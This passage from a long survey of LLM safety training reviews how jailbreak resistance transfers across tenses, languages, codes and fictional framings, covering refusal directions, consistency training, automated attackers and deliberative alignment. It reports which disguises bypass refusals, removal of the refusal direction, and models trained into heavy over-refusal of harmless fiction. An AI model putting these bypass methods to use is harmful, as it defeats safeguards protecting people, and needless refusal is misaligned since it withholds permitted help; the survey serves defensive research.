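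The 50 test requests were new to the model, but they used the same disguise as the training examples. Future-tense versions would have been a natural held-out attack, since they had succeeded for 25% of requests with the untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion do not report trying them on the tuned models. They also do not report how often those models refused harmless questions about the past, such as those history students ask. The experiment shows that a developer can patch this rewording, much as one can patch a single code, but it does not show whether the patch covers other rewordings.

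### Does English safety training carry over to other languages?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also guessed at why refusals seemed to carry over from English to other languages but not from the present tense to the past. They suggested that models appear to represent a concept in much the same way in any language, but need different representations for different tenses. If they are right, English safety data alone should protect against harmful requests in most other languages. Researchers have tested translation far more than any other kind of rewording.

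*Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) reported an encouraging early result from training models with DPO on English data alone. For one small multilingual model, the probability of producing toxic text fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. However, the experiments measured how models continue open-ended text, and a model can stop producing toxic text without learning to refuse requests.

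Later experiments on refusal itself point in different directions:

- Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 that had already lost their refusal behaviour through deliberate editing, and used DPO to restore it with various mixes of languages.
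- Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *English as Defense Proxy*, took 50 harmful requests in English and added an instruction to reply in a particular language. They then fine-tuned models to give a fixed refusal in that language. With ten languages, this made 500 examples.
- Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers. They collected the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three smaller models on them with LoRA.

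Krasnodębska and colleagues tested on new RefusEU requests. Both of the other teams used MultiJail, a benchmark of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages.

| Study | Training prompts | Training responses | Model | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | 2,889, English | English refusals, preferred to harmful answers | Llama 3.1 70B | 67.9% | 5.1% |
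| | | | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.4% | 2.5% |
| | 34,668, in 12 languages | The same, in 12 languages | Llama 3.1 70B | 67.9% | 0.5% |
| | | | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.4% | 3.5% |
| Zhang, Guo and colleagues | 500, English | Fixed refusals in ten languages | Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.2% |
| | | | DeepSeek 7B | 22.4% | 0.9% |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | About 28,000, in ten languages | o1-mini's own replies | Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
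| | | | Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| | | | Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. In the six languages with less training text, such as Slovenian and Latvian, attacks on their larger model succeeded 9.1% of the time after English-only training and 0.8% after training on all 12 languages. In Slovenian, the English-only figure was 19.8%.

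The 12-language set was also 12 times as large as the English-only set, so quantity could explain part of the gain. Another run suggests that coverage mattered more. Training on six high-resource languages (those with plenty of text available) used six times as much data as English alone, but lowered the rate in the other six languages only to 5.2%. Adding those six languages doubled the data and lowered their rate to 0.8%.

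The smaller model did slightly better when trained on English alone than on all 12 languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained it on one language at a time, with equal amounts of data, and English gave the best average. Attacks across the 12 languages succeeded 2.5% of the time after English training and about 21% after Latvian training. Attacks in Latvian also succeeded less often after English training (6.2%) than after Latvian training (8.1%).

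Some of this may be due to models replying in English. After English-only training, the share of replies in the user's own language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A model that switches to English can give the refusals it learned in English, and the scoring counts these as safe even if the user cannot read them.

### What the conflicting studies trained on

Zhang, Guo and colleagues paired English prompts with refusals in ten languages, so the model probably learned to refuse in every language of the test. Their results are therefore not strong evidence for English-only training. The language of the refusals matters because much of the weakness seems to lie in the reply. Before any training, they varied the languages of the prompt and the reply separately. For Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time when both were in a low-resource language (one with little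 text available), 13.0% when only the reply was, and 2.9% when only the prompt was. The model seems to have often recognized harmful requests in Swahili or Javanese without having learned to decline in those languages.

Also translating the prompts was nearly as effective for safety, leaving an attack success rate of 1.1% on Llama 3 8B. But the model's accuracy on knowledge questions in other languages fell from 47.0% to 25.2%, whereas it fell only to 44.2% when the prompts stayed in English. Zhang, Guo and colleagues measured side effects with multiple-choice questions like these and did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. All 500 of their examples end in a refusal, and the past-tense results suggest that training only on refusals can make a model refuse too much.

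In the distillation study, safety worsened even though the training covered many languages, so poor transfer between languages can't be the main reason. Gemma 2 2B deteriorated about as much in high-resource languages, where attack success rose from 2.9% to 16.9%, as in low-resource ones, where it rose from 7.2% to 25.3%. The content of the answers is a likelier cause. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues had another model sort o1-mini's replies, it classed 57% as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive topic but stay safe. A small model could easily learn to discuss such topics without learning where to stop. Leaving out the boundary answers reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it.

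All three models also got worse at school mathematics, so some of the harm probably came from forgetting, a common effect of narrow fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, the rise in attack success was too small to distinguish from chance.

The same training recipe can give different results on different models, as with the refusals for incomplete requests. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), after training on high-resource languages alone, harmful requests from a translated set still succeeded 1.2% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 5.9% on that set and 23.4% on MultiJail. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, reports that most studies identify uneven pretraining as the cause, because it leaves a model with weaker representations of some languages.

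*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) did not test safety training. It tested a classifier for answers and a prompt that asks the model to check its own reply. The prompt's effect varied widely. With Qwen2.5 7B, it cut unsafe answers to plain harmful requests by 82% in Swahili but more than doubled them in English.

When Atil and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B without defences, it gave unsafe answers to 6% of plain requests in English and 50% in Telugu. English is usually the safer language, but the order reversed when they also recast the requests as logical formulas, with 74% unsafe answers in English and 40% in Telugu. They suggest that models are better at interpreting unusual requests in their stronger languages. A safety corpus could therefore include plain requests in every language and still lack requests that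 combine a language with another disguise.

### A refusal direction shared across languages

Researchers have also looked inside models to see whether refusal in different languages relies on the same mechanism. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. One can average these over many harmful prompts, average them again over harmless ones, and subtract:

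$$
r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}
$$

The result, $r$, is called a refusal direction. Adding it to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes the model less likely to refuse.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied this direction in 14 languages. Removing the direction computed from English prompts also weakened refusal in the other 13. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had a similar effect, typically raising compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel. These results are consistent with the idea that a model can reuse what it learned from English refusals in other languages.

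Wang, Wang and colleagues propose that translated requests can succeed, even if the refusal mechanism is shared across languages, because the model separates harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which compares how close each prompt lies to others in its own group and to those in the other group. A score of 1 means clean separation and 0 means that the groups overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.23 for Chinese.

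Their own figures for Yoruba do not fit this explanation well. Yoruba's score in the same model was 0.32, higher than German's, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Separation between the groups may be part of the explanation, but it does not by itself predict which languages are unsafe.

Yoruba was also the only language in the set with very few resources, so the claim of universality was largely untested in the languages where it matters most. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English direction reduced compliance to about 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions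 computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. This is unsurprising, because the model rarely refused in those two languages and so there was little refusal to measure. Ivanova concludes that languages share the refusal direction to different degrees.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports similar results for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of language and model, harmful prompts in these languages produced less than a tenth of the refusal signal that English ones did. The internal representations suggested that the models had encoded the concepts without connecting them to refusal.

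Smaller components of a model may be less stable than the overall direction. In exploratory tests on Gemma 2 2B, one internal feature was associated with refusal in English but with compliance in Japanese. However, the tests covered only the first 30 tokens of each answer, and a polite Japanese preamble could delay a refusal beyond that point. Even if the reversal is real, it need not rule out a shared direction, which averages over many such features.

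These findings make the training results less contradictory. English examples should help most in languages where the model already connects harmful requests to refusal, as it does in German. For a language such as Bashkir, the model probably has to learn that connection from the safety corpus. Nobody has yet tested this directly by measuring the shared direction before training and checking whether it predicts the gain in each language.

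### Consistency training

The methods described so far need a suitable response for every disguised request in the safety corpus. The distillation study shows how much can go wrong in choosing one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind took the response from the model itself. If a model refuses a plain request but answers the same request inside a jailbreak, its refusal can be the training target for both. The developer only needs pairs of prompts, one plain and one disguised.

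They compared two ways of doing this. Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, works on the model's words. Before training, the model answers the plain prompt, and this answer becomes the target for the wrapped one. Activation consistency training, or ACT, works on the activations, and trains the model to process the wrapped prompt as it originally processed the plain one. For a single pair of prompts, the losses are

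$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} &= -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{plain}} \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}) \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} &= \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\bigl\| h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{0,t,l}(x_{\text{plain}}) \bigr\|^2
\end{aligned}
$$

$x_{\text{plain}}$ and $x_{\text{wrapped}}$ are the two prompts, and $y_{\text{plain}}$ is the original model's answer to the plain one. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of a response under the model in training. The activations at token position $t$ and layer $l$ are $h_{\theta,t,l}$ for the model in training and $h_{0,t,l}$ for the original model, which stays fixed. $\mathbb{E}_{t,l}$ averages over positions and layers. BCT's loss falls as the model in training becomes more likely to answer the wrapped prompt with the original refusal. ACT's loss doesn't depend on a reply and falls as the two sets of activations move closer together.

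ACT can compare only tokens that the two prompts share. Irpan and colleagues found that training on all positions was unstable, so they used the longest stretch of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. This suits a jailbreak that puts a story before an unchanged request. However, a translated or coded request may share only the markers that close the message with the plain one, which would leave ACT very little to match. BCT doesn't have this restriction because it needs only the answer to the plain prompt.

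For training, the researchers wrapped harmful requests in several jailbreaks, including role play and long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs where the model refused the plain version and answered the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They also tried DPO on the same pairs of answers, with the refusal marked as preferred, and ordinary fine-tuning on an older model's answers. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model from 2025. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests, while XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless requests that look harmful.

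| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 36.2% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 12.5% |

BCT blocked nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. ACT led to far fewer of these refusals but left over half of the ClearHarm attacks working. The trade-off was milder on the open model Gemma 3 27B. BCT lowered attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%, while over-refusal stayed at 7.0% on XSTest and rose from 2.9% to 10.6% on WildJailbreak. The harmless sets had only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

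Developers normally include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in safety training. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation, but they expect such requests to reduce over-refusal. The past-tense experiment makes this plausible, because training on more ordinary conversations reduced over-refusal, though it also let more attacks through.

Consistency training uses fresh answers, which were hoped to be better than an older model's, since those can reflect outdated rules or weaker abilities. The jailbreak results are mixed. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on the older answers gave weaker protection than BCT but caused less than half as much over-refusal on WildJailbreak. The models trained on older answers scored slightly lower on a test of general knowledge.

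The two versions also changed models differently. In related experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's beliefs, BCT made the answers to plain and wrapped prompts more alike while the activations moved further apart. A model can evidently learn to give matching answers without processing the two prompts in the same way. ACT brought the activations together but barely changed the BCT loss. Training with both methods on the jailbreak data gave about the same result as BCT alone.

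Consistency training can only spread behaviour the model already has. If the model answers the plain request, the method will teach it to answer the disguised one too, which is why Irpan and colleagues filtered their data. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites 2026 work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse. The method also assumes that the wrapper around a request is irrelevant, and Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much.

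BCT's 2.9% attack success rate comes from a test that mixed wrappers from the training data with new ones. The paper reports only this combined rate, so we can't tell how well BCT protects against each kind.

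## Generating the training examples with an automated attacker

In consistency training, as in the tense and translation experiments, researchers chose the disguises themselves. An automated attacker, which is a second language model, can generate them instead. It keeps rewriting harmful requests into new disguises and tries them on the model the developer wants to protect. The developer trains that model on the disguises that worked, and the attacker starts again on the improved version.

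An automated attacker directs training at the current model's weaknesses. Training could also succeed without covering every disguise, because many disguises may be combinations of the same few parts, such as a story and a change of language. A model trained on enough combinations might then recognize new ones. The extra training time is moderate. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that training a single model as both attacker and defender takes 44% to 48% longer than training against fixed attacks.

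### WildJailbreak and its four kinds of prompt

An early version of the idea used an attacker that did not learn. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, had GPT-4 search logs of real chatbot conversations for tricks that users had tried. It found about 105,000 tricks, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters. Language models then disguised plain harmful requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tricks for each. The resulting collection, WildJailbreak, later supplied the prompts for measuring how protection weakens with distance.

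WildJailbreak contains about 262,000 prompts with responses. It includes 50,050 plain harmful requests and 50,050 plain harmless ones that resemble them. It also includes 82,728 disguised harmful requests and 78,706 harmless requests disguised with the same tricks.

To find out what each kind contributes, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The last column of the table covers human-written jailbreak templates from a separate source.

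| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused | Success of outside templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 44.3% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.0% |
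| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |

After training on plain requests, most of the disguised ones still worked, as mismatched generalization would predict. A model trained only on disguised prompts still answered a fifth of the plain harmful requests. When the training data had no disguised harmless examples, the model could treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm, and it refused more than half of the harmless prompts written in that style.

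The disguised harmless prompts also made the model safer against the outside templates, whose success rate fell from 44.3% to 16.0%. Adding them doubled the amount of safety data, but none of the added examples was a refusal. They probably helped because style no longer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the model had to learn what the user wanted, and this carried over better to unfamiliar styles. The case for the plain harmless prompts is weaker, since adding them to the plain harmful ones lowered the refusal rate on innocent look-alikes only from 10.4% to 6.4%.

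The 1.7% in the bottom row was measured on new prompts that the same attacker made with the same tricks. The outside templates are a better test of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks, and 14.0% of those templates still worked.

### Attackers that learn from the defender

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, let the attacker improve. They had GPT-4o extract strategies from ten published papers, whose subjects included codes, changes of tense, role play and persuasion. The attacker model applied these to a pool of 4,000 harmful goals. The defender was a model that earlier training had already hardened against jailbreaks. Each round of the contest had four steps:

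1. The attacker reviewed its failed attempts and wrote new ones.
2. Two other models judged whether the defender's answers were harmful.
3. The researchers fine-tuned the attacker on its successes.
4. Once the attacker had succeeded on 95% of the goals or completed five passes, they trained the defender to refuse the successful prompts. They mixed in 20,000 ordinary conversations to keep it helpful.

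They tested both models on 100 new goals, with eight attempts at each, and counted a goal as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked. In the first round, the attacker's success rate rose from 55% to 73%, and training the defender cut it to 4%. In the second, the rate rose to 9%, and training the defender further cut it to 7%, a difference of two goals.

Fiction and role play made up about a quarter of the attacker's successful strategies in the first round and less than 5% in the second, when neutral technical language and indirect questions made up nearly half. Honest users also write in these ways, so a defender that learns to refuse such prompts may refuse more of their requests. Wang, Qin and colleagues do not report over-refusal, and they trained on the XSTest look-alikes, so those prompts cannot fairly test for it. The defender's average score on general tasks held steady,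 although its accuracy at school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 68.5%.

On five attacks from outside the loop, which the strategy papers did not cover, the average success rate fell from 20.8% to 7.9%. Nearly all of this drop came from one attack, whose success rate fell from 100% to 38%. Three of the others had never worked on the original defender.

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) taught an attacker 20 ways to disguise requests, then trained both the attacker and the defending model with reinforcement learning. Five automated attacks that were not used in training succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B between 44% and 75% of the time before training, and between 11% and 55% of the time afterwards.

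Wen and colleagues also trained a defender against a fixed attacker. It answered 12.7% of the harmful disguised requests from WildJailbreak, compared with 19.8% for the defender trained against a learning attacker. But it refused 18.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 5.5% for the other defender. In this experiment, letting the attacker learn mainly reduced over-refusal.

### How DARWIN trains a guard

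Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, kept the attacker's knowledge in an explicit list of strategies. They trained a guard, a separate classifier that labels each prompt safe or unsafe, and did not change the language model itself. The guard started as Qwen3Guard, an existing classifier with eight billion parameters.

The pool began with 50 strategies. New candidates came from public sources and from automatically altering existing strategies, including by combining two of them. The system discarded any candidate too similar to one already in the pool, then tried the rest on a small language model and kept those that succeeded at least 80% of the time. The pool grew to 200 strategies.

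The attacker applies one strategy to a prompt and, if the guard catches it, adds a second and then a third. It keeps a table of how well each strategy has worked when applied after each of the others, and updates the table after every attempt. It also analyses failures and revises the strategies involved. The guard's decisions therefore influence both which combinations the attacker tries and which strategies are added to its pool.

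The attacker disguises harmless prompts too, looking for ones that the guard will wrongly block. Another model checks that each disguised prompt still asks for the same thing, and the prompt keeps its original label. Qi and colleagues then train the guard to minimize

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(G_\theta(\tilde{x}), y)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(G_\theta(x), y)\bigr]
$$

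Here $x$ is an original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is its disguised version and $y$ is the correct label for both. $G_\theta$ is the guard with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the guard assigns to the correct label. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the original prompts and was 1 in every experiment.

Suppose the guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for a plain harmful request and 0.2 for its disguised version. The loss terms are −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11 for the plain request and −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61 for the disguised one. The disguised version therefore causes most of the change in the guard, while the plain request's term preserves the guard's accuracy on plain prompts.

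Training ran for 20 rounds, each with new attacks on the latest guard. The 500 examples in each round were 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised harmless ones, and the original of each. All 20 rounds together used only 500 disguised harmful prompts, far fewer than WildJailbreak contains.

The finished guard caught an average of 95.0% of the harmful prompts in nine public test sets, up from 84.7% for the original Qwen3Guard. Qi and colleagues compared it with guards trained on the same amount of data in other ways. A guard trained on a fixed set of attacks, all from the final attacker with its 200 strategies, caught 89.6%. Another guard caught 92.5% when that attacker generated new prompts against it during training but kept the same pool of strategies. Generating attacks during training and expanding the pool contributed similar amounts, and together they reduced the share of harmful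 prompts missed from 10.4% to 5.0%.

Training on disguised harmless prompts helped here as well. The finished guard let through 80.0% of one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A version trained without disguising the harmless prompts let through 59.0%, and one trained with no harmless prompts at all let through 25.0%.

### Attacks from families kept out of training

Qi and colleagues also reserved some families of attack for testing. They applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests. The guard labelled 54% of the resulting prompts safe when the pool held 50 strategies, and 26% when the pool had grown to 200.

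Two comparisons help explain the fall. A guard trained on the original 50 strategies throughout still let through 49%, so more training on the same strategies helped little. Another guard, trained with a growing pool, let through 38% when its decisions no longer affected the pool or the choice of combinations. A wider range of strategies therefore seems to help even without feedback, and aiming them at the guard's current mistakes helps further.

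The remaining 26% of disguised harmful prompts from these families would reach the language model, which might still refuse them. This miss rate is about five times the rate on the public test sets, and it was measured on single prompts that nobody had adapted to the guard. If each new attempt had an independent 26% chance of passing, an attacker would get at least one prompt through 59% of the time in three attempts and 78% in five. Attempts are unlikely to be independent, since some families may nearly always pass and others almost never, but a persistent attacker should still succeed more than 26% of the time.

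The paper does not name the reserved families, so it is unclear whether they included codes. Qi and colleagues separated them by how the attacks work rather than by wording, so they should be more than rephrasings. Some strategies in the training pool do change the format or language of a request. The reserved families were new only to DARWIN's own training, and Qwen3Guard may have seen similar attacks before.

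DARWIN's attacker is also a harder test for the earlier defenders. With up to 60 attempts per request, it succeeded on 92% of requests against the final defender from *Lifelong Safety Alignment* and on 97% to 100% against three models trained with MAGIC. The 7% success rate against the Lifelong defender came from a test with eight attempts per goal. DARWIN's successful attacks on that defender took about 17 attempts on average, so the extra attempts explain some of the difference. They matter much less for the MAGIC version of Qwen2.5 7B, where successful attacks took about three attempts. A defender's resistance to the attacker it trained against is therefore poor evidence that it will resist others.

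### Do new attacks recombine old ones?

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025), Dabas and colleagues argue that new jailbreaks mostly recombine a limited set of skills from earlier ones, and they train models on combinations of those skills. If they are right, a defender could prepare for attacks that do not exist yet.

An audit in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) supports the claim about recombination. It sorted 2,521 published attacks into a taxonomy. Of these, 161 fitted none of the categories, but manual review found no new type of attack among them. Many were vague labels or methods aimed at other kinds of system. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows that a short list can still produce great variety, since its 67 building blocks combine into more than 100 million valid variants.

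However, the number of blocks depends on how finely one divides them. Jiang and colleagues counted 5,688 clusters of tricks, while DARWIN's pool has 200 strategies. A broad category can also cover almost any new trick. A taxonomy may list "requests in code" as one entry, for example, but that entry includes every code anyone will ever invent. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) notes that attackers can generate codes at random, which makes it impractical to filter them all.

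A defender needs to know whether training on some disguises in a category protects against the others. In the eight-code experiment, training on a code gave little protection even against small variants of it, which almost any taxonomy would put in the same category. So even if researchers can sort disguises into a few categories, a model may still have to learn an open-ended number of them.

An automated attacker that learns from ordinary users may also get too few examples of encoded requests. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed a red-teaming challenge, in which people were invited to try to break a system. Fiction and impersonation appeared in 51% of the dialogues, while encoding and similar techniques had the lowest success rate, at 9.4%. Specialists seem to have more success with codes. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most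 of them from experienced red-teamers, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers. Neither collection is a random sample of attacks, but a defender trained mainly on what ordinary users try could be poorly prepared for skilled attackers.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested which strategies an attacker finds when it starts with none. They rewarded it for prompts that kept the original intent and drew a specific, convincing answer, and it settled mostly on fictional framings. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the attacker's successful prompts and tested the model against five other attacks, scoring its answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for the most harmful.

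The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43%. The same training procedure reduced it by only 29% when the prompts came from a single existing attack, so the source of the examples made a difference. Three attacks that mostly reframe the request lost between 46% and 75% of their effect. But the score for translation into little-used languages fell only slightly on one set of requests, from 0.091 to 0.079, and rose on the other, from 0.040 to 0.115. These scores are low, but they suggest that training on reframed requests did little to defend against a disguise that changes the words.

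The defender also came to refuse most requests involving fiction, even harmless ones. It refused none of 100 ordinary prompts, but complied with only 44% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 8% of those set in games or stories. Wen and colleagues measured 91% compliance on XSTest for the same model before any such training, though with a different judge. The trained model would be close to useless to a novelist, but Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this as a reasonable trade-off because so many jailbreaks use fiction.

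These results support the recombination view for framings much more than for codes. None of the outside attacks in the *Lifelong Safety Alignment*, *MAGIC* or *CHASE* tests was a code, and DARWIN's reserved families are unnamed. The most direct evidence on codes is still the eight-code experiment, where training on seven codes did little to protect against the one left out.

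## Teaching the model to reason from a written policy and to judge its own answer

An automated attacker supplies more examples of what to refuse, but the model must still infer the rule behind them. A developer can also teach the rule directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to train a model on the text of a safety policy and how to apply it. The method is meant for reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, including o1.

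OpenAI gave two reasons why ordinary safety training fails. The model has to respond without time to think about a difficult request, and it has to infer the developer's standards from many labelled examples because it is never shown the standards themselves.

### How deliberative alignment works

The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
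2. It gives this model prompts sorted by type of harm, and puts the relevant part of the safety policy in the system prompt, the text that comes before the user's message. The model writes reasoning that cites the policy, then an answer. A second model, which also sees the policy, filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers.
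4. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own reasoning and answers, and a judge model that has the policy provides the reward.

The second and third steps can be written as

$$
\begin{aligned}
(c, y) &\sim \pi_0(\,\cdot \mid s_k, x) \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} &= -\log \pi_\theta(c, y \mid x)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $s_k$ is the policy for its category of harm, $c$ is the reasoning and $y$ is the answer. The helpful-only model is $\pi_0$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The policy appears in the first line but not in the second, so the model has to learn to reason from the policy without seeing it.

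As in consistency training, the model is trained on its own answers. It answers a prompt with the policy included, then is trained to give the same answer to that prompt without the policy. No person has to write the reasoning or the answers.

In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it also refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. By contrast, several of the methods described earlier improved safety but made models refuse more harmless requests.

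### Applying the policy to a decoded request

OpenAI illustrated the method with a request in a simple letter code. The user asked for a payment method the police could not trace and added instructions meant to make the model comply. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message letter by letter. It then looked for the relevant policy, concluded that the user wanted help breaking the law, and refused.

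This example shows why the method might work on disguises that are missing from the safety corpus. A model that responds immediately has to connect the coded text itself to refusal, whereas a reasoning model can first decode the text into plain language, where its safety training is strongest, and then apply the policy. It needs to be able to decode, which it learns in pretraining, and to make a habit of checking the decoded request, which it can learn from undisguised examples.

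OpenAI tested this idea with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what that part contributes. The researchers left encoded or non-English examples out of the safety data, then checked how the trained model handled requests of the missing kind. OpenAI reports that the model generalized strongly to safety scenarios outside its training data.

This is the main evidence that a safety corpus may not need to cover every format. In the eight-code experiment, by contrast, training on seven codes did little against the eighth. Long and colleagues trained Llama to refuse straight away, whereas o1 could decode the request first. But the experiments also differ in the model, the amount of data and the use of reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show that reasoning made the difference.

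The ablation leaves several other questions open. A model can probably decode common encodings and widely spoken languages with little effort, because they appear often in pretraining text. A code newly invented by an attacker may take so much effort to follow that the model never considers the policy. Leaving out one family of disguises is also a milder test than leaving out all of them, since the remaining examples may teach the model to look for tricks in general. Context-shifting jailbreaks need no decoding, but they present the request as an ordinary task, so the model has to infer a purpose that the request doesn't state.

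The jailbreaks in OpenAI's wider tests were also old ones, not attacks adapted to the new method. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that people had essentially designed them against models without this training, and he expected new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought.

A small experiment from January 2026 gives some reason to doubt that English examples are enough. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes safety training on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which translating the safety reasoning into other languages worked better than training in English alone. BlueDot suggests this is because reasoning models tend to reason in the language of the prompt, so a model trained on English reasoning has to make the same checks in languages its safety training didn't cover. A much larger model such as o1 may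 handle this better.

OpenAI's later work on character and values, which did not involve disguises, had mixed results on how far this kind of training generalises. In one experiment, OpenAI mixed a small amount of data showing good traits into reinforcement learning, and behaviour improved across dozens of evaluations, even when the data came from a single domain. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before the final training stages. The choice of documents affected behaviour on tests similar to the training data, but the effect faded on less similar tests.

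### Safety Chain-of-Thought

Outside researchers cannot repeat OpenAI's ablation because the model, the policy and the data are private. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest open equivalent in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*. Their method, Safety Chain-of-Thought, trains ordinary models to write a short summary of what the user wants, identify whether the request falls into any of eight categories of harm, and then refuse or answer.

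They started with 4,994 harmful requests and had GPT-4o-mini reword them using slang, unusual dialects, role play and several kinds of persuasion. They also added harmless questions with the same kind of analysis before the answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with LoRA, which took about three hours on two GPUs.

To see what each ingredient contributed, Yang and colleagues trained one version of the model on the reworded requests with plain refusals, and another on the original requests with the safety analysis. The table averages the attack success rates against these versions over three groups of disguises. The training data didn't include translation or altered spelling, but it did include rewordings similar to the third group.

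| Disguise | Model | Untuned | Rewordings only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (five languages) | Llama | 22.8% | 14.2% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| | Mistral | 37.0% | 7.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Altered spelling (three kinds) | Llama | 10.3% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| | Mistral | 39.0% | 5.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Role play, persuasion and technical terms (seven kinds) | Llama | 8.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
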